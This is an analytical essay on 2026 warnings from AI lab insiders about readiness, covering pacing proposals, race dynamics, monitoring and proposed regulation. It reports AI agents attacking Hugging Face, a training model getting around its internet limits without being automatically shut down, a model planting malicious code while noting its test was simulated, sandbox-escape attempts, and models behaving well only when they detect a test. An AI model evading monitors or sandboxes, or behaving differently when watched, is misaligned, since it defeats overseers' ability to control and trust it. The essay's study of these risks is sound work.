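Pachocki's account suggests that if a safeguard weakens as models improve, a lab that works steadily may still be further from ready than it was a year earlier. He was hopeful that researchers could repair the method, and he said that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than the model before it. But he expected progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far people could trust their monitoring.

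He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was defence, because people will need capable AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. He also wanted OpenAI to keep working towards recursive self-improvement, which he called the only way to remain at the frontier, though he doubted that a great acceleration was right for researchers as a whole. Steven Adler had described the same trap, but this description came from someone working near the top of a lab. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its account of the speed-up over the same weekend as the warning. On 28 August, nine days before the essay, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

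To get out of the trap, Pachocki wanted governments to turn company rules such as the Preparedness Framework into mandatory safety standards for everyone, enforced by outside auditors, agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

Dario Amodei had already said in January that it was "deeply unclear" whether social, political and technological systems had the maturity to wield the power that AI was about to give them, Quartz reported. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, he published a proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026).

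He had changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, no worse in its intentions but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. People will be able to check part of that forecast by September 2027, at least if a swarm gets loose.

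His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

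Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators can verify a slowdown but do not cause one, so the company did not reverse its February decision to stop promising a unilateral pause. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and he said researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they used that time well. For example, if alignment needed three more years and dangerous systems were two years away, one extra year would be just enough, though Amodei did not claim to know either number.

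He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine". The argument is good for technical research but poor for everything else, because governments could have spent 2023 and 2024 learning to verify treaties, track chips and test models, and labs could have improved their security, without waiting for stronger models. Most of the gaps Brundage listed in public could also have been worked on without them.

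The other chief executives answered quickly. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but the details still needed work. He linked it to Google DeepMind's own call for an industry-wide standards body. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right."

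None of them promised to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan in their replies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei had in mind, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test inside OpenAI.

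In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity did over the next year would matter greatly. He said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He thought a good outcome was possible but would probably require the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path.

He did not say which actions. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but complained, according to Common Dreams, that Wang offered "no solution except a milquetoast call" to proceed thoughtfully. Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed that the labs stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate a deal with China.

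Some readers had made the same complaint about Coxon, but it is fairer against Wang, who runs one of the labs. Someone who has resigned can be right about a danger without being able to fix it. The complaint no longer holds against the warnings in general, since Brundage, Adler, Coxon, Pachocki and Amodei all asked for particular policies. A better criticism is that most of the executives' remedies need somebody else to act first. In September, Axios described AI leaders as wanting governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain them.

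### What a warning adds once the bosses agree

By the autumn of 2026, the companies' own websites contained almost everything the public could learn from the statement that nobody was ready. This was a real change from 2024, when OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Brundage's departure with good wishes and did not mention readiness. The change was smaller than it seems, though, because Altman and Brockman had conceded in May 2024 that an enormous amount of work remained.

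Researchers who leave can still disclose facts that an executive would not volunteer, as Jan Leike did about compute. Brundage's private list of gaps would be more useful now than his famous warning, because the leaders have already conceded the warning but the list is still not public.

Coxon and Amodei described nearly the same danger in the same week but disagreed about what to do. Amodei concluded that Anthropic should stay at the frontier and seek agreements, while Coxon concluded that a company that understood the stakes had no right to take the gamble. Evidence about alignment research can't settle this disagreement, because it depends partly on whether less careful labs would take Anthropic's place if it withdrew, and partly on who is entitled to impose such a risk on other people.

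The executives' agreement did weaken one old reply to leavers, that they were disgruntled. It strengthened another, that the whole thing was an advertisement.

### Marketing before a share sale

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A company that says its product may end the world is also saying its product is extraordinarily powerful. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readings of Amodei's essay ranged from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to a complaint that pacing was nowhere near enough. Coxon had anticipated the marketing charge and wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt."

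The charge does not fit most of the people who left. Coxon gave up shares that had not yet vested, and Daniel Kokotajlo had been ready to lose most of what he owned. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan for its most important problem would not obviously win over investors.

The charge of self-interest has more force against executives, though it counts more against their remedies than against their diagnosis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race, had just had two profitable quarters, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. An agreed limit on the pace of development favours whichever company is ahead when it begins, and Amodei himself presented pacing as a way to do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Karpf therefore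 asked who should set the pace, and whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

Azeem Azhar, an investor and writer on AI, suggested that if Anthropic was honest about the risk of extinction, the risk should appear in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). Companies can be sued over misleading statements in an S-1, so they write it more carefully than a post on X. But their lawyers also list remote risks there to protect them from such lawsuits. Including extinction would therefore prove much less than Azhar thought, though leaving it out would be quite strong evidence of insincerity.

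### The people who stayed

People who resign and publish a warning are not a random sample of staff. If ten of a lab's 2,000 researchers resign in alarm, it could be that only ten were worried, or that 1,500 were worried and only ten were able to leave. The number of exit statements therefore doesn't show how many researchers were worried.

A better check is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that current employees of the frontier labs published in July. They wrote that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They added that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

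That sentence about the world is a "not ready now" claim about one specific thing. The site listed 1,171 names at one point, and Nolan later counted more than 1,300. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July, also under the title *Pacing the Frontier*, when it had 1,134 names: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Coxon, Chughtai, Josh Engels and David Robinson of OpenAI signed while they were still employed. So did Hubinger, Marks and Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic.

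The strong version of the selection objection, that only people who leave are worried, is therefore wrong. But the letter cannot show what share of staff agrees, because signing was voluntary and each of the four companies employs far more people than signed. The signatories also included recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. Signing carried little risk at Anthropic, since Amodei's name was near the top. Even so, almost a quarter of all signatories on the July copy were anonymous, which suggests that some thought signing might be risky.

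The 70 public comments on the copied list show how much the letter's signatories disagreed. Alex Cloud of Anthropic did not think the world was ready for AI research with almost no human input. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety testing at Meta, wrote that the controls that might keep people in charge of superhuman AI were "not on track to be ready". But Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet and only wanted the option to slow down. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and said people might never need it. The letter is good evidence that people in a position to know accepted Brundage's narrow claim, but it does not show that most of them shared Chughtai's forecast.

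Some signatories also wanted the statement to show people what others thought. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone in the United States, China and the labs sees that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, who left OpenAI in 2024, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". This reasoning is sound if each lab would hold back when it expected the others to do the same. If each would rather cheat while the others held back, a signature changes nothing, and outside evaluators matter much more.

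### Sceptics of takeover

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger," he said, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state. He reasoned that AI will mediate all the information people receive.

If LeCun is right, Coxon's forecast is wrong, but Brundage's statement still holds. Brundage counted governing AI beneficially as part of being ready, and a world in which a few companies control what everyone reads has not done that. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because a slowdown that governments and leading labs run together could leave even fewer people in control. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, made nearly the same point as LeCun but still signed the July letter. He thought many pause proposals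 would concentrate power, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis would be worse than one designed in advance.

Control over AI development is already fairly concentrated. Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa, two Indian researchers, asked why companies that think their systems could have civilisational consequences should still decide how fast to develop them. They also thought the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something was going wrong.

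TVW also reported a related objection, that talk of doomsday distracts from harms happening now and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. Fixed costs do weigh more on smaller companies. A $10 million audit is 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and 10% for one that earns $100 million. Legislators can exempt smaller developers, as California did when it applied SB 53's main duties only to the largest. The distraction objection has been less persuasive since July 2026, because a break-in at a real company by a lab's own agents is a present harm. The evaluators and incident reports that Amodei wanted would also help with ordinary failures.

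### Governments

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. TVW describes his approach as executive orders to limit state regulation, plus a voluntary arrangement under which labs let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. Trump's argument is strong against a unilateral slowdown, and Amodei agrees with that part. But it assumes the winner will be able to control the AI it builds, and Hubinger and Pachocki had just said that no lab yet knew how to control the coming systems.

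The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also criticised the essay, calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei had written of preserving America's lead, so the suspicion had some basis. That suspicion also shows how hard his third step would be.

Britain's government answered Coxon through its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. A spokesperson told CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*) that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. Anthropic, however, had not shared its newest model, Mythos 5.1, with any security body outside the United States, and a government with an excellent testing institute can still be unready if the labs decide which models it may test.

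The warnings led to bills in Congress but no new law. The day after Coxon's post, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had recently introduced a bill to regulate advanced models, said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines". Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation, and later that month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. The pause would work like the promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2023, except that it would bind every developer in the country, though not laboratories in China.

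The bill will expire with the current Congress at the start of January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to start again under a president who can veto it. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that action "can't wait until 2027". Responding to the growing number of engineers and scientists, she asked how many more it would take. Geoffrey Hinton had recently given Congress "maybe a year".

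Sanders asked the new Democratic majority for a national moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence. The moratorium has the clearer public support, since most Americans in the September poll opposed building data centres rapidly. But people can object to a data centre because of its noise, its water use or their electricity bills without having any view on whether AI will escape human control.

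## October to December 2026: David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh on what preparation would take

Most of those who gave warnings in September wanted more time, and two later texts are about what the labs would have to do with it. David Robinson, who left OpenAI at the start of October, wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports. Shaya Zarkesh, who had left Anthropic in late August, wanted the labs to trust each other enough to slow down together, and thought Anthropic's high opinion of itself made that harder.

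### Robinson's argument

Robinson published his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, in The Atlantic on 3 October, the week he resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. Globes, an Israeli business daily, reports in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He now thought that tightening particular rules would not be enough.

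Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture. He argued that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence start with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI calls this habit iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

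Robinson cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September and had warned that a rapid acceleration in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. "If this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over," Robinson concluded, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quoted only the second half of the sentence, without the condition.

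The condition matters because a company can learn from its mistakes only if it survives them and can undo the damage. Robinson was a little less alarmed about timing than Christiano. A week after the essay, he told NPR that loss of control worried him most but was probably "a little ways out", according to the transcript in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

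### The shutdown that did not trigger

Robinson's main evidence was two failures at OpenAI. The first was the July attack on Hugging Face. The second came after OpenAI had improved its security, when a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model off automatically. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational account on a Chinese financial news site, adds that somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

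This second failure is strong evidence about OpenAI's culture, because it came after the company had been warned. It is weaker evidence that failures are becoming more serious. According to a September report by the Press Trust of India, the agent had got past a web filter and queried an outside chatbot, which does far less harm than breaking into a company. The increase is visible only over a longer period, from chatbots that gave bad answers to agents that hack.

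Both failures also happened inside OpenAI before any release, so strictly speaking they are not failures of iterative deployment. They show that the company also learned by trial and error in its own testing and training, where outsiders could not see the problems or help find them.

Robinson's criticism extended beyond OpenAI. He noted that Anthropic had admitted accidentally switching off some of its own safeguards through a wrong setting. He called an environment where such things can happen "no place to grow artificial minds that could be smarter than we are".

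### When the loss doubles

A simple model shows why the same method can be sensible for years and then become reckless. If each release has a 10% chance of a serious failure, the company will probably have one within seven releases and has a 99% chance of having one within 44. Robinson's word "guarantees" is fair over a long enough run, even though no single release is likely to fail.

Suppose a failure costs $1 million on the first release. In one case the cost doubles with every release, and in the other it doubles until it reaches $10 million and then stops growing. The average loss is 10% of the cost.

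| Release | Cost of a failure, doubling | Average loss | Cost of a failure, capped | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $0.1 million | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| 4 | $8 million | $0.8 million | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| 7 | $64 million | $6.4 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 12 | $2,048 million | $204.8 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| All 12 together | | $409.5 million | | $9.5 million |

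If each release is worth $5 million to the company and its users, every release in the capped case is worth the risk. In the doubling case, only the first six are. The company does nothing differently at the seventh release, so its staff could easily carry on with a method that had always worked. Robinson made a similar point to NPR, saying that trial and error had worked well for chatbots but that agents that act in the world need far more rigour.

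The model leaves out the best argument for iterative deployment, which is that developers can learn from failures. If each release halves the chance of failure while the damage from a failure doubles, the average loss stays at $0.1 million. Robinson is right only if the chance of failure falls more slowly than the damage grows. To keep the average loss from rising in this example, OpenAI would have to reduce the chance of failure from 10% on the first release to about 1 in 20,000 on the twelfth.

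A company could not confirm a disaster rate as low as 1 in 20,000 just by launching models and watching the results. Even twelve launches without a disaster would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a disaster rate as high as 22% per launch. To believe the rate was 1 in 20,000, people would need some understanding of why the system will not fail.

The harm from failures also need not keep doubling. Many failures have natural limits. For example, a model that leaks a user's pictures would not leak twice as many if it were twice as capable. Robinson's argument requires only that some failures have no such limit, and irreversible loss of control would be the clearest example. If each release carried a 1% chance of that, the chance over twelve releases would be about 11%, and nobody could apply what they learned from it because the loss would be permanent.

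His former colleagues argued about whether the method had been a mistake from the start. According to 华尔街见闻, Miles Brundage said it might have made sense in the days of GPT-3, but people had since died in cases linked to AI and the industry was now heading for extinction-level risks. The X user roon told him not to regret it, because iterative deployment had been a huge success. In the model, both can be right, since Brundage was talking about the later releases and roon about the earlier ones.

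Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, called Robinson sober and unideological, and agreed that practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. His support is useful because Robinson had disclosed hiring a public relations firm, and some critics suspected that the resignations were an organised campaign.

### Two remedies on different timetables

Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models and their successors make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wanted it before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's.

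The borrowed expertise would mostly protect people from each other's mistakes. Robinson gave NPR the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, but whose mistake does not bring down a plane because the airport has enough independent checks. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had kept planes safe, run a reactor or stopped a financial system from collapsing. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026).

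He could not have met everyone at a company that size, but someone who oversaw 12 safety reports would probably have come across such experts if they had much influence. OpenAI could start hiring them at once. An automatic shutdown could also take only weeks or months to build. This is the part of the preparation a lab could plausibly finish before more capable models arrive.

He said this had not already happened because staff were so busy rushing from one launch to the next that they hardly had time to consider large changes, let alone make them. If so, he could do little about it from inside, and he left to build outside pressure on OpenAI and its competitors.

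The new science has no timetable. Robinson wrote that the industry lacked a full working definition of how an aligned system should behave, and that its tests could not show whether a system was aligned because a model may notice it is being tested and behave well for the test. 华尔街见闻 presented his point alongside an experiment from the week before, in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated cybersecurity task. In 29.2% of runs, the model planted malicious code in software outside its assignment. It often noted in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

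That remark makes the result hard to interpret. Astra may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real, or it may behave the same way in the real world. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that when a model is so aware of being tested, its good behaviour cannot show whether it is aligned or misaligned.

Making further progress depend on this science is in effect a call for a pause of unknown length. Robinson did not say how to tell when the science was good enough, or what should happen if one lab refused to wait. The Argentine report *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* (C5N) says he was still working out how to put his change of approach into practice.

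### How far a lab resembles a reactor

The July and September failures fit the nuclear comparison well in one respect. When a reactor's instruments detect a dangerous reading, control rods automatically drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, and no one has to be persuaded that the alarm is real. A lab can build a similar automatic shutdown, which matters because a fast agent can do a great deal in two and a half hours.

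Nuclear engineers also plan for a weakness found in similar safety filters, where one fault can disable several at once. Suppose each of two shutdown systems fails 1 time in 100. If a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, such as one wrong setting, both systems fail together about 1 time in 900, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the failures were independent. Anthropic's wrong setting was a mistake of this type, and the labs could hire people skilled at finding shared causes.

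The comparison is much weaker when it comes to failures. Engineers understand a reactor's failures physically. Just after shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 6% or 7% of the heat it makes at full power, so a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat still makes around 200. Engineers can calculate how quickly that heat falls and how much water will carry it away, and they know the temperature at which the metal around the fuel fails. Nobody can do a calculation like that for a model's behaviour, which is why Robinson needs his second remedy as well as his first.

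Unlike a reactor, an AI system may also look for gaps in its own safety systems. Robinson told NPR that labs keep AI inside sealed test environments, called sandboxes, while training it in skills that include breaking out of them. Anthropic had reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. At that rate, a hundred runs would have a 78% chance of including at least one attempt. More layers of protection will stop most attempts, but a capable enough agent might find a way through all the layers at once, and the arithmetic of redundancy would then no longer hold.

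Nuclear plants also acquired much of their discipline by trial and error, which complicates the comparison. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake, but the reactor was at low power and was not seriously damaged. The staff at Three Mile Island did not learn of that incident in time. After the accident the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share such lessons, and regulators demanded better training and control rooms.

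Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* also says that aviation and nuclear power learned their lessons from disasters that killed thousands of people. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, thought AI differed in its speed. He said it had advanced in a few years about as far as aviation did between the Wright brothers and an industry carrying billions of passengers, so it lacks the time aviation had to learn from its crashes.

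This does not refute Robinson, because a lab can copy the habits that nuclear plants adopted after 1979 without first having its own Three Mile Island. Sharing near misses between companies would be an easy place to start. But this does weaken any hope that copying those habits will be enough. Three Mile Island caused no deaths that later studies could clearly detect, so the nuclear industry got a severe warning with limited harm to people. Robinson wrote that his worst case, an irreversible loss of control, would do more harm than any single meltdown. It might also be the first accident large enough to change the AI industry's habits.

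Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* turned his comparison into a call for regulation. The essay was mostly about how companies work, and Tom's Hardware said he didn't discuss rules. But in the NPR interview, he said that government could make redundancy "an expectation". Globes reported that a White House task force had 120 days to recommend what the federal government should be responsible for, which would put the deadline around the start of February 2027.

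### OpenAI's reply and the scope of the essay

OpenAI spokespeople replied that the company was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. Constantin reported that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

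Evidence supports the claim about pausing. OpenAI had paused training in September, and in the same week as Robinson's essay it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Altman and Brockman had much less to point to in May 2024. But OpenAI made both decisions after finding a problem, which fits Robinson's description of a company that corrects itself after the event. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the summer, when OpenAI's agents were already capable of more than the company could contain.

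Better monitoring would directly address the September failure if it includes a working shutdown. OpenAI's quoted replies did not mention experts from aviation or nuclear power. The staff who would have to do the work were also changing. Mint reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety chief, had left, and that the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

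Robinson's title and nearly all his inside knowledge concern OpenAI. He also wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough", but for the other companies he relied on public incidents such as Anthropic's wrong setting. He made both kinds of claim about readiness, telling NPR that OpenAI was not "in the right ballpark", either in where it stood or in where it was on track to be. Robinson had helped to write the rules, and his claim that OpenAI was not on track went further than Brundage had gone two years before.

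### Zarkesh and the most responsible lab

Shaya Zarkesh wrote about a different obstacle. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built the company's internal research infrastructure. In his open letter *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) said he had left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

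He thought Anthropic's founders had sincerely believed that the world would be safer if people who understood the risks of AGI were among those building it, and he did not accuse anyone of bad faith. But he worried that people who think their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good have a moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes every sacrifice of safety that keeps it ahead easier to justify.

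An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Anthropic's staff think the chance of disaster is 10% if Anthropic leads and 20% if a rival does. Racing would raise Anthropic's chance of leading from 30% to 70%, but it would also add three percentage points to the chance of disaster whoever led. The overall chance of disaster would be 17% if Anthropic held back and 16% if it raced, so racing would be the altruistic choice.

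If the rival's real figure is 15%, holding back gives 13.5% and racing gives 14.5%, so racing makes the world more dangerous. The answer changes at 17.5%. Anthropic's case for racing can therefore depend on a few percentage points in its estimate of the rival's figure, which nobody can measure.

The rival's staff may also believe that they are the responsible ones. If both labs race, neither becomes more likely to lead. If each has an even chance of leading, Anthropic's original estimates hold, and each lab's racing adds three percentage points, the danger rises from 15% to 21%. In Zarkesh's account, caring about the public gives a lab a reason to race, whereas in the game that illustrated Steven Adler's argument, labs raced for profit and caring about the public gave a lab some reason to hold back.

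Zarkesh thought this reasoning gave Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially Sam Altman and OpenAI, because a more charitable view of them would make it harder to justify its own speed on safety grounds. He thought individuals, himself included, had a similar incentive, since people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work does harm. He did not notice how much he was rationalising until he left.

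As evidence, he pointed to changes in Anthropic's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether it should do research on making models more capable. Then it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It had also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. More recently, it had backed away from a plan to stop offering business customers zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of their conversations. Such records presumably help a company catch misuse.

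Each of these moves has an innocent explanation, since models changed a great deal over the period and a company might reasonably decide in 2026 that something it had avoided in 2021 was now necessary. But the moves all went in the same direction, as his theory predicts. He also reported that the bar for any decision that risked falling behind seemed very high. He was in a position to see this, although he gave no example of a safety measure that Anthropic had rejected for that reason.

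His own letter contains the best evidence against his argument. He wrote that Anthropic had recently delayed its next frontier pretraining run, moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. He called these meaningful sacrifices and said Anthropic deserved a great deal of credit for them, as well as for valuable alignment research and precedents on safety and transparency. A lab that delays a training run is willing to risk some of its lead, so the moral motive to stay ahead cannot be as strong as the simplest version of his argument suggests.

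He still judged that Anthropic had probably done more harm than good by speeding up the race. It had pushed the frontier itself, put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement, and helped China through distillation (training one model on another's output). His judgement of the net effect is much less secure than his account of the motives, because it depends on how fast the other labs would have moved without Anthropic.

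### Trusting a rival's safety step

Zarkesh proposed that Anthropic question its low opinion of its rivals so that it could negotiate. He thought the labs' decision about how to slow down was the highest-stakes negotiation so far. He was encouraged that OpenAI had published its models' perplexity losses without any promise that competitors would do the same, and called this "a true olive branch".

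Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which falls as pretraining improves. If every lab published these figures, the labs could agree, for example, that perplexity on a shared set of texts should fall by no more than 5% in six months. A lab whose model started at 8 would then have to stay at 7.6 or above for those six months.

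He acknowledged that pretraining loss is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, because later training can make the model far more dangerous and safeguards can make it less so. Two labs' models could have the same perplexity even if one lab had trained its model intensively to hack. Tests of dangerous abilities would measure the risk more directly, but they are becoming harder to run well. He also accepted that OpenAI might prefer a limit based on perplexity because such a limit would suit the company.

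Some ambiguity would remain even with evaluators inside every lab, so each lab would have to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the agreement. Zarkesh feared that Anthropic would find a reasonable objection to every possible mechanism and be unable to tell which objections came from its interest in staying ahead.

The advice is sound only if the rivals deserve some trust, and Robinson had just given Anthropic's staff good reasons to worry about OpenAI. People who are biased against a competitor can still be right about it. Published losses and resident evaluators help because they let a suspicious lab check some of what it would otherwise have to take on trust, so it can agree to a limited slowdown without first deciding that its rivals are good people.

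Zarkesh addressed his letter to one company and had inside evidence only about that company. His knowledge of the others came from hundreds of conversations after he left, with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. The mechanism he described could operate in any lab whose staff believe they are the careful ones. The race could also continue even if every lab had the safety engineers Robinson wanted.
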